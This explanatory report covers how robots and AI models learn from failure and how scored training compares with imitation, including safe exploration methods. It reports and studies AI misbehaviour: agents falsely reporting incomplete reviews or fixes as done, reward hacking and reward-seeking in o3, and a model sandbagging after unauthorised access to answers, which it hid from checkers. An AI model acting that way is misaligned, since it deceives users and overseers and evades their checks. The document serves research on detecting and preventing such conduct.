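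Xie and colleagues turned these findings into written rules for GPT-6.1-Sol, instructing it to test an assumption with a small, reversible movement before doing anything irreversible, to recheck earlier steps, and to change at least one important decision after a failure. Success within three attempts rose from 75.0% to 90.0%, and the rate of false claims that a task was complete fell from 22% to 14%. However, the researchers wrote the rules after studying failures on the same 40 tasks, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

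### What a label of failure can teach

LEAF also tested whether robots could learn during training from recordings of failure. Xie and colleagues trained two versions each of two smaller robot policies, π0.5 and DM0.5-MEM. One version learned only from successful attempts, and the other learned from both successes and failures, with the outcome written into the instruction. In the test, the policy always received the favourable label, "success", as in Physical Intelligence's Recap. The table shows how many of 31 unseen variations each version solved within three attempts.

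| Policy | Successes only | Successes and labelled failures |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 30,000 training steps | 5 | 3 |
| π0.5, 50,000 training steps | 7 | 2 |
| DM0.5-MEM | 6 | 1 |

Adding failed attempts to the training data also reduced success on the variations used in training. One likely reason is that the amount of training stayed the same, so each failed attempt replaced a good example. The experiment doesn't show how much of the decline this explains. The labels were also crude because they applied to whole attempts. If a robot grasps a card correctly but drops it at the end, the good grasp is labeled a failure too. Recap avoids some of this confusion by evaluating individual actions.

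Labels of success or failure can be enough to teach a machine to notice when it is likely to fail. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, trained a small detector on thousands of attempts by existing robot policies, using only these labels. The detector uses a policy's internal activity to estimate the chance that the current attempt will fail. If the estimate gets too high, the arm retraces its recent movements and the unchanged policy tries again. On long simulated tasks, this reduced the failures of three policies by 19%, 30% and 48%.

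The method doesn't diagnose the mistake, so it suits chance slips better than problems that remain when the robot tries again. Backing away from a locked door and returning to it doesn't reveal which way the key turns, and any objects the arm has knocked over stay where they fell. False alarms can also do harm. On a set of easier tasks, one policy succeeded about 124 times for every failure, so interrupting and spoiling just 1% of its successful attempts would lose more successes than rescuing every failed attempt would gain.

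A detector may also need better labels if errors leave few visible signs. In *AED*, Yeh, Hung and colleagues (2024) interfered with simulated robots at critical moments, such as when they were about to grasp an object. The researchers knew when each resulting error began, and they used the failed attempts to train a detector for unfamiliar rooms.

Outcome labels can therefore teach a machine to recognize that an attempt is going badly, but they teach it little about what to do instead. LEAF's training and feedback tests both suggest that a machine learns little from a record of failure unless the record includes the cause. A person who takes over from the machine may not explain the cause, but the correction at least shows an action that works.

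### False reports of success

If a robot reports that it has failed, someone can inspect the scene and help. A false report of success removes that chance, and people or other machines may then build on unfinished or dangerous work. Inaccurate reporting is therefore a safety problem in itself, even when the original mistake was small.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured false reports in office and programming work. The researchers gave 12 AI models five review tasks, such as checking the security of a billing service, and used the computer's records to see which files each model had opened. All the files in a task were small enough to read in full. The test was lenient, since reading one distinctive line of a file counted as having looked at it.

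The models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Their reports on these incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

- 52.8% falsely claimed that the review was complete.
- 27.5% didn't mention the gap.
- 19.6% admitted that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Reviews falsely presented as complete missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for reviews that covered every file. Reviews presented as incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that more checking was necessary. A user who was wrongly told that a review was complete had no such warning and might have released a payment system with a serious flaw.

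These rates shouldn't be applied to all AI work. Smyth and colleagues designed large, demanding tasks because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful without checking whether the work was done, but didn't test this explanation.

False claims are also common in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. One agent said it had fixed a database by adding code to create the missing tables. The code did nothing because it discarded every instruction that began with a comment, which all of them did. The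 user discovered this only after restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

Resolving such a problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's working time. The false report can also harm later training, because an automatic grader that accepts it without checking the work rewards the false claim and makes another more likely.

A separate check can catch many false reports if it has records of what the agent did. The researchers built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with those records. It scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 80 with the same records but only a simple request to find unfaithful claims.

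## Does being scored on results teach worse habits than copying people?

In reinforcement learning, a grader assigns the score, and it can be a set of tests, another model or a person. If the grader reads only a coding agent's report, the agent can get full marks for claiming a repair it never made. Training then makes such claims more frequent, although no developer wanted them. An agent that only copies good work has no grader to fool, which is the main safety argument for imitation. One large experiment suggests that long training on scores can make a model's honesty depend on whether it predicts that honesty will score well. But imitation reproduces whatever is in its examples, and bad examples of one narrow task can affect a model's behaviour far beyond that task.

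### The case for copying

In behaviour cloning, the right answer is fixed before the learner acts. If a person steered a delivery cart five degrees to the left, the recorded angle stays at five degrees whatever the cart does, so training can reduce the error only by making the cart better at predicting the person. A reinforcement learner's score depends on its own actions, including their effects on the scoring equipment. Suppose the cart earns a point per metre, measured by a sensor that counts wheel turns. Spinning the wheels in mud then scores as well as driving, so a cart that once got stuck by accident may learn to do it again.

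A machine trained to copy people is also easier to predict. Engineers can inspect the examples before training, and in situations like those shown, the machine does roughly what a person would do. In unfamiliar situations it can go badly wrong, like the cart that never got back to the path, but nothing in its training favours errors that look good to a grader.

In Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, made the case against scores. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the worry that such training gives systems an incentive to get a high score rather than to help people, and that systems are learning to game the grading. Christiano told the audience that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports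 him saying that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they believe an evaluator is looking for. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks better graders would help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. His argument against trusting scores doesn't imply that copying alone would be safe.

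Penalizing bad behaviour doesn't necessarily stop a score from rewarding it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that when a monitor misses some violations, training can favour breaking a safety rule over respecting it. For example, suppose an agent can finish a job only by breaking a rule. Finishing earns 1 point, and the monitor deducts 5 points if it catches the violation, which happens one time in ten. Breaking the rule earns an average of 1 − (0.1 × 5) = 0.5 points, while respecting it earns none.

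### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of reinforcement learning, expect scores of this kind to matter more in future. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they credit human data with making language models very general, but predict that the next generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities mostly by learning from their own experience. They see some safety advantages in this. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and people who dislike what it does can give feedback that changes the score. In principle, developers could correct a bad score gradually.

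*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts much of the forecast and agrees that the most powerful future systems may have more in common with MuZero, a 2019 program that learned games by playing them, than with language models. But it strongly disagrees that developers already know, even in outline, how to make such systems follow instructions or care about people.

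The disagreement is about scores that include human approval. Anything that produces approval raises such a score, including pressuring or deceiving the person who gives it. A defender of learning from experience can answer that a weak learner will try these tactics clumsily, get caught and lose points, and so learn to avoid them before it is capable enough to succeed. But the learner could instead learn only to avoid deceiving people who will notice. Its behaviour would be the same in either case as long as the supervisor can spot every deception.

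### Exploiting a grader and thinking about one

Researchers distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what would score well and acting on the answer, whether or not the result is what the designers intended. The table uses four examples from Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*:

| | Reasons about what will score well | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Takes an unintended action that scores well | Writes code that only passes the tests, having concluded that this will score higher | Steers a boat in circles in a racing game |
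| Behaves as intended | Solves the task properly, because the grader would probably catch a cheat | Solves the task properly without considering the grader |

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early and famous case, a program playing a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program circled to collect them instead of finishing the race. Unlike that program, today's language models have a concept of a grader, and according to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, they routinely hard-code answers to pass tests, train on test data and play down problems in order to score well.

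A model that solves the task properly because cheating would be caught is the most difficult case for safety testing. It passes every test for good behaviour but may act differently when its input suggests that nobody is checking.

### One training run at OpenAI

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect such models. They studied four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these were not the versions the public used.

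The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing what a grader and some other party each preferred, so that the copies learned this false information. Telling a model what its grader wants and seeing whether it obeys would be simpler, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because a model could simply have imitated it.

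The other party is necessary because a model that learns of a grader's taste for single quotation marks might assume that users share it. So one copy learned that the grader wants a feature *f* while the other party wants the opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. If *R* is the share of answers that contain the feature, the measure is

$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other doesn't})-R(\text{other wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

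The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and 100 percentage points for one that always follows the grader.

The researchers began with three programming style choices that have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a comparison, European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each other party grew from the early to the late versions of the model. The gaps between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on short programming problems and weaker or uncertain on some longer tasks.

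They then replaced style with honesty. In this test, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain editing tool, and the model can't finish its coding task without that tool. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one rewarding task completion and the other honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
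|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When both versions believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one, so an ordinary honesty test under those conditions would have rated it safer. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report.

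To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a different party, and tested whether the gap identified that party. It did for the model trained to please the grader and the one trained to please OpenAI's leadership. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, though less than before that training.

These experiments compare early with late reinforcement learning. No model was given a comparable amount of imitation training instead, so the experiments can't show that copying would have avoided the change. The result may also not generalize. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Training on scores can probably produce reward-seeking, but it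 doesn't always do so.

Leading models show other signs of it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". They also cite evidence that models can track their graders without writing about them. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

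### Why varied training may not help

When a machine learns the wrong lesson, engineers usually make its training more varied. In a well-known case that Højmark and colleagues mention, a game-playing program was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin around in training should remove that error, because running to the right would no longer reliably earn the reward. But no placement of the coin would expose a program that has learned to work out what its grader rewards, because that program would collect the coin wherever it was and training would have nothing to penalise.

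Training on a wider variety of tasks could even make reward-seeking more likely. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has up to 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are ten kinds, but only ten chances if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader checks for can help with every kind of task, so it has 10,000 chances in both cases.

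*Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of this idea, in which reward-seeking reasoning can be very rare at first and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough. Each time the reasoning starts out ten times rarer, the variety of tasks must be multiplied by roughly the same factor for it to still dominate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks.

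Like reward-seeking, doing what the user asked works across many tasks. Both strategies earn the same score when the grader judges correctly, but reward-seeking earns more when the grader makes mistakes. Whether training favors reward-seeking therefore depends on how often graders are wrong and which strategy the model tries more often at the start.

### How cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on programming tests can make a model more responsive to its graders in general. Højmark and colleagues applied their measure to two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit such tests. The question was again one of style, so cheating could not affect the answer. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training in reward hacking raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points. In Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, the gap rose from 2 to 15.

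The wider effects can be worse than a change of style. Højmark et al. cite 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid et al. at Anthropic and by Wang et al. in which models trained on open reward hacking also misbehaved more on requests unlike those in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes from recent evidence that reward hacking generalises widely.

One partial remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the training instructions but not the score. Developers tell the model that exploiting the test is acceptable in this exercise. The model may still learn the exploit, but it no longer learns to disobey its instructions. Højmark and colleagues report that this reduces the spread of misbehaviour but does not reliably prevent it.

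Scored training can make a model broadly better as well as broadly worse, depending on what it rewards. OpenAI's Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and found broad improvements on tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own training tasks. After 100 rounds of training, a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, behaved better in areas that the training had not covered and was harder to corrupt by asking it to play a bad character. The results for two other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data were not good enough for them or they had less room to improve.

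### When the examples are bad

Misbehaviour can also spread without any score. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to imitate answers to programming requests. The answers contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. The models then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, calls this emergent misalignment and considers it a sign of how quickly AI systems can drift from intended behaviour, according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI’s safety cracks widen*.

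The context of the examples mattered more than the code. Training on insecure code didn't have the same broad effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a good reason, such as a lesson on security. A plausible explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would give such an answer, which is a malicious one if the flaws are planted secretly but a helpful one if they are supplied for a lesson. Inoculation prompting appears to work similarly, by changing what an action implies about the assistant that performs it.

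A model that learns by copying is only as safe as its examples, and inspecting them won't catch every problem. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### Keeping a scored learner close to a copier

Developers commonly train a language model by imitation first and then improve it with reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitator. The penalty uses the KL divergence, the measure of difference between two sets of probabilities from the discussion of on-policy distillation. If π₀ is the imitator, π the new policy and *R* the score, training tries to maximise

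$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where *y* is an answer or a course of action. The number β sets how much the penalty counts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy for this objective:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The new policy takes the imitator's probability for each option, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the cart earns 1 point for delivering its parcel, nothing for waiting, and 3 points for circling the flower bed, because of a flaw in the scoring. The imitator almost never circles:

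| Action | Score | Imitator | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 1 | 90% | 95.4% | 93.0% | 23.2% |
| Wait | 0 | 9.9% | 3.9% | 1.4% | under 0.1% |
| Circle the flower bed | 3 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 76.8% |

With a strong penalty, the cart waits less and delivers more, which is what the engineers wanted. With a weak one, it spends most of its time circling. The change is abrupt because β, which sets the penalty's strength, is inside an exponent, so a setting that looks safe can be close to one that isn't. If the imitator gave circling a probability of exactly zero, that probability would stay at zero for any β and any score.

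This last property makes the KL divergence a better safeguard than some other measures of distance. One alternative, the total variation distance, limits how much probability can move between actions, however unusual the new actions are. A cart allowed a distance of 10% could then circle a tenth of the time even if its imitator never circled.

### Why the imitator is a weak anchor

The safeguard assumes that the imitator rules out what the person would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a good imitator can't rule these actions out. It learns from a limited number of recordings, so it has to leave some probability for actions it hasn't seen. Training penalizes it severely for ruling out an action the person then takes, but hardly at all for giving a one-in-a-thousand chance to an action the person never takes.

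A policy can be close to an imitator, as measured by KL divergence, without being close to the person imitated. Suppose the person never circles the flower bed and the imitator circles it with probability 0.001. A new policy that also circles it with probability 0.001 has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator but an infinite one from the person.

The problem is greatest in new situations. Suppose it never snows in the recordings. Then the hypothesis that the driver "steers along the path" fits them just as well as the hypothesis that the driver "steers along the path until it snows, then does whatever scores most". A careful imitator prefers the simpler hypothesis but can't rule out the other. If the second takes 20 more bits to write as a program, it gets about 2⁻²⁰, or a millionth, of the weight of the first.

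A reinforcement learner can exploit that one-in-a-million probability by behaving normally until it snows and then maximising its score. The switch adds a penalty of about 14 nats (20 × ln 2), the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. After that the penalty barely grows, because the learner's actions match the second hypothesis and the imitator comes to assign them high probability. Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the total penalty doesn't depend on how long the learner goes on maximising its score.

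More recordings help surprisingly little. As they accumulate, the simplest event that has never happened becomes more complex, and the learner's penalty for exploiting it rises slightly. But this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

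The proof concerns an ideal imitator that no real computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues also tried a simple experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. The learner played a teacher talking to a student, and Mixtral played the student. A program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 by how positive it sounded. The imitator was Mixtral without further training, and the learner had a fixed KL allowance of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. Ten nats is enough for the learner to always produce a pattern that the imitator would produce in one conversation in 22,000.

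The learner, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to write nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The first few empty messages used much of the learner's permitted divergence from the imitator. After that, the imitator predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the learner also removed blank lines to fit more replies, and so more points, into the available space. A separate language model compared the transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the trained one 85% of the time under the smaller limit and 89% under the larger.

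Silence stayed about as frequent or became more frequent when the conversations were made longer and the allowance was unchanged, even though the average penalty per word fell. A low average can therefore hide a complete change of behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues recommend watching the total penalty.

A silent teacher is harmless, and this learner changed its behaviour without first encountering a new situation. But the experiment confirms that a learner scored on results can adopt simple behaviour that its imitator rates as unlikely and that the people who produced the data would almost never show.

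### An imitator that rules things out

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. Suppose that under one hypothesis the person steers left 70% of the time, steers right 30% of the time and never drives into the pond, while under another the figures are 50%, 49% and 1%. The imitator then steers left 50% of the time, steers right 30% of the time and never drives into the pond. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks a person what to do.

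If the true description of the person is among the hypotheses, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A learner that stays close to the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the person, and it can't do anything the person never does. The imitator asks for help less and less often as it learns. However, nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and a system that does only what a person might do would give up some of the superhuman ability Silver and Sutton hope for.

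Other constraints act on the network instead of its outputs. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that when models learned to cheat on mathematics problems, the direction of the changes to their networks shifted much more than in clean training. Restricting the changes to directions from a clean run delayed the cheating and preserved more of the models' real ability.

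### Faults of the score and faults of the data

The silent teacher resulted from both flawed scoring and the imitation-trained model it started from. The scoring program gave half a point for an empty reply, and Mixtral was likely enough to produce one that training could reinforce it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes why the starting point matters. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model tries, so a strategy that is slightly more common at the start earns more rewards, becomes more common still and may displace the alternatives. Two models trained with the same scoring method can therefore develop different habits because they imitated different data beforehand.

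Some faults belong mainly to one kind of training. Spinning the wheels to fool a distance sensor comes from the score, since no driver in the recordings did it. The late o3's dependence on its grader also seems to come from the score, though the evidence is a single training run. The hidden security flaws in Betley and colleagues' examples are a fault of the data, and a perfect copier would reproduce them. One bad habit can spread to many others with both kinds of training, which suggests that the spread comes from how networks generalise. On-policy distillation avoids the flawed test by using no task score, but it passes on the teacher's faults.

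Engineers can check demonstrations for faults before training starts, though they may miss some harmful examples. A flaw in a score may not show until a model is capable enough to exploit it, so engineers need to check the score again while training each new model, even if it was safe for the previous one.

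## How can a machine learn from errors that must never happen?

Suppose the delivery cart comes to two unmarked footbridges. One is a permanent shortcut to its customers, and the other will drop it into the pond. Trying both bridges will destroy the cart, but it can't find the shortcut without trying at least one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Because of this problem, no method can guarantee good results for a learner that starts with no knowledge, gets no help and cannot undo its errors. The cart can avoid the gamble by copying an expert who knows the right bridge, but if it has seen only faultless driving, it has no practice in getting out of trouble.

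Every method for learning about an error without making it in the real world relies on outside knowledge, such as a simulator, a cautious starting policy or a person who answers questions. Some of these methods have made robots much safer during training, but they fail where that knowledge is wrong or missing.

### Why correction helps least with fatal mistakes

The usual theory of learning allows individual errors as long as they become rarer. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million decisions meets this standard if its error rate, 0.1% so far, keeps falling. But the standard is no use for a cart that sinks on its first mistake. Plaut and colleagues point out that some definitions would even count a learner stuck in "Hell" as successful, because every action there is equally bad and the learner therefore always picks one of the best.

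An expert's corrections don't solve this, because DAgger's guaranteed advantage over cloning disappears when even the expert can't undo a mistake. Spencer and colleagues find that the other imitation methods they compare do no better in the worst case. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that when mistakes are irreversible, an error rate of κ in just one situation can cause an extra loss on the order of κT², even with an expert available to answer questions. A learner therefore needs a way to learn about fatal mistakes without making them.

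### Making the errors somewhere harmless

A robot can make dangerous errors in simulation as often as necessary. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated errors to teach a real robot what to avoid. The robot watches one video of a person doing a household task, such as putting a bottle in a fridge, and then adapts the person's movements to its own body by trial and error. Before the robot starts, a set of networks learns from random and noisy movements in simulated rooms. Each network predicts one type of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a lost grip, and the robot uses the highest prediction as its measure of a movement's danger.

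In the real room, the robot considers several movements similar to the person's and performs those with the lowest predicted danger. If they all look too dangerous, it reverses its last movement and tries another way. If that keeps failing, it goes back to the point where it picked up the object and chooses a different grip.

Across seven tasks, a human monitor judged 14.2% of the robot's actions unsafe when it explored without the predictions, and 0.6% when it used them. Imitating the same simulated data improved safety much less. Policies that copied only the safe actions acted unsafely 10.8% of the time, and those that copied only the successful runs did so 9.5% of the time, although both performed only some stages of each task. Bahety and colleagues think a small amount of noisy data can be enough to teach a network what is dangerous but not how to do the task.

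The networks cover only the failures that the designers listed, in scenes like the simulated ones. Reversing a movement also won't repair a dropped glass. Some jobs are too unpredictable to simulate. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the example of a software sales representative who deals with clients by email. No simulator could cover everything clients might need, and nobody can restart a relationship with a real client who has left.

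In human-gated DAgger, a person takes over when an accident threatens, and the trained policy had no collisions in its real-car test. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that a machine usually finds out only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was, so the near misses that prompt a takeover are valuable. But the person has to recognise the danger in time, and a nervous person will also take over when there is none.

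A trainer can also supply the errors, as Peng and colleagues did with flawed reasoning for language models. For a robot, the trainer can show a few violations under controlled conditions before the robot starts to practise. The robot can learn to estimate danger from these examples, then keep improving its estimate as it works.

### Blocking a risky action

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, built an influential early system of this kind. It has two policies. The task policy tries only to do the job, and the recovery policy tries only to reduce risk. A third network, the safety critic, decides which of them acts. For a situation *s* and a proposed action *a*, it estimates

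$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,c_{t+k}\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\;a_t=a\Big]$$

where *c* is 1 at a step that breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise. An attempt ends at the first violation, so this is roughly the chance of a future violation, and γ, a number just below 1, gives distant violations slightly less weight. If the estimate is below a set threshold, the task policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise the recovery policy acts instead.

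The task policy could keep proposing the same dangerous action without ever learning what follows from it. To prevent this, training treats the result of the recovery policy's action as the result of the action the task policy proposed. If proposing a shortcut past the pond always leads to a detour, the cart learns that proposing it doesn't help.

In six simulated settings, Recovery RL's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's. On a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was three times better. However, the critic can block only the dangers it detects. It also learns partly from violations during practice, so the method reduces violations but doesn't prevent them all.

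A machine that recognises danger also needs to know what to do about it. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested three robot policies in simulation. Whenever a policy proposed a short sequence of movements, a filter first tried it in an exact copy of the simulator. If the proposal broke a safety rule, for instance by pushing another object more than 5 mm, the filter tried 15 more of the policy's proposals and chose the one with the fewest violations. If none of them was safe, it also considered two simple escape movements, such as lifting the arm. On two families of tasks, the share of safe attempts rose by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. For the policy π0.5 on a set of longer tasks, it rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 88.0% to 83.0%.

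Bolla then tested whether learned safety estimates could replace the exact simulator. Given one dangerous case and one safe case, the best networks rated the dangerous one higher 86% of the time. But a network that never saw the proposed action did equally well, so this figure mostly reflects how dangerous the situation was. When the networks compared safe and unsafe proposed actions in the same situation, they were right only 55–56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

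Part of the reason may be a lack of suitable examples, since only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe proposals. SafeMimic's networks did help to choose safe movements, perhaps because the random movements in their training data gave them more contrasts between safe and unsafe.

For π0.5, most of the safety gain remained when the filter skipped the policy's other proposals and considered only the escape movements. A reliable way to back off may therefore matter more than a better choice among the policy's own proposals, though Bolla showed this only with an exact simulator. That simulator was also too slow for a real robot, taking 5 to 8 seconds to deal with an unsafe proposal when the robot makes a new decision every quarter of a second.

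Filters can also interfere with a robot's task. *VLPSA* (2026) describes a filter that protects a robot's whole body. The filter improved collision avoidance in every case. It also raised the success rate on some tasks, because collisions no longer ended the attempt, but it hindered others.

### Setting a limit on harm during training

Reinforcement learning often discourages harm by subtracting points, but a large enough reward can make up for the lost points. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart by maximising the reward subject to a limit on harm. For safe exploration over N training drives, the objective is

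$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}J_r(\pi_n)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J_c(\pi_n)\le d\;\text{ for every } n$$

Here πₙ is the policy on training drive *n*, J_r is its expected reward, and J_c is its expected cost, such as the number of steps with a wheel on the grass. The limit *d* applies to the first training drive as well as to the finished policy.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that already respects the limit. It may come from recordings or from an imperfect simulator. Their method, SOOPER, lets the learner try an action only if

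$$\text{cost so far}+\text{cautious estimate of the cost to come}<d$$

The estimate assumes that the cautious policy takes over after this action. It also includes a penalty for uncertainty, which is high where the predictions of several learned world models differ. Suppose the limit *d* is 0.5 and the cart has already used 0.2. A detour has an expected cost of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.3, which brings the total to 0.6. This exceeds the limit, so the cautious policy drives instead. When additional data reduce the penalty to 0.1, the total falls to 0.4 and the cart can try the detour.

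The learner practices mostly inside its own model of the world. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the learner gets the reward that policy would have earned from that point. The learner therefore does better than the cautious policy only if it finds a better route within the limit.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres. In five repetitions, the car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and kept to the cost limit throughout training.

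The method needs an initial safe policy, and someone has to return the machine to a starting point after each attempt. A more serious problem for fatal errors is that the limit applies to the average cost. If a fall into the pond has a cost of 1 and *d* is 0.01, the limit allows an average of one fall per hundred training drives. Setting *d* to zero doesn't solve this, because the left-hand side of the condition can't be less than zero, so the cautious policy would always drive instead of the learner.

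One way to allow for uncertainty about how a machine moves is to sample several models of its motion and require the policy to stay within the safety limits under all of them. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* and report safe exploration on real robots. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends safety guarantees to training on human feedback. It proves that, under its assumptions, every policy the learner tries, including the slightly altered versions it uses to explore, is very likely to stay within the limits.

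### Asking when plausible experts disagree

An imitator can avoid fatal experiments by asking the demonstrator. The cautious imitator described earlier, which asks when its hypotheses about a person disagree, comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Each hypothesis is a model of the demonstrator, with a weight that reflects how probable it is given the demonstrator's actions so far. The imitator's rule is

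$$\pi^{i}(a)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi^{\alpha}}\pi'(a)\qquad\qquad\Pr(\text{ask})=1-\sum_{a}\pi^{i}(a)$$

where Π^α is the set of models it takes seriously. A model belongs to this set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the more probable models. Suppose three models have weights of 90%, 9% and 0.9%, and α is 0.05. The second model qualifies because 9% is more than 0.05 × 99%, but the third doesn't because 0.9% is less than 0.05 × 99.9%. A smaller α brings in more models, which makes the imitator safer but also makes it ask more often.

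Cohen and colleagues prove that if α is small enough, the true model of the demonstrator very probably never leaves the set. As long as it stays there, any event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control is also unlikely with the imitator in control. Unlike most theory of imitation, the proof doesn't require the world to restart after a failure, and it doesn't require a list of dangerous events either. If the demonstrator would almost never drive into the pond, the imitator is unlikely to either, though it may share any dangerous habits the demonstrator has.

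The price is the number of questions. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step *t*, |A| the number of possible actions and *w* the initial weight of the true model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{3}\Big]\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

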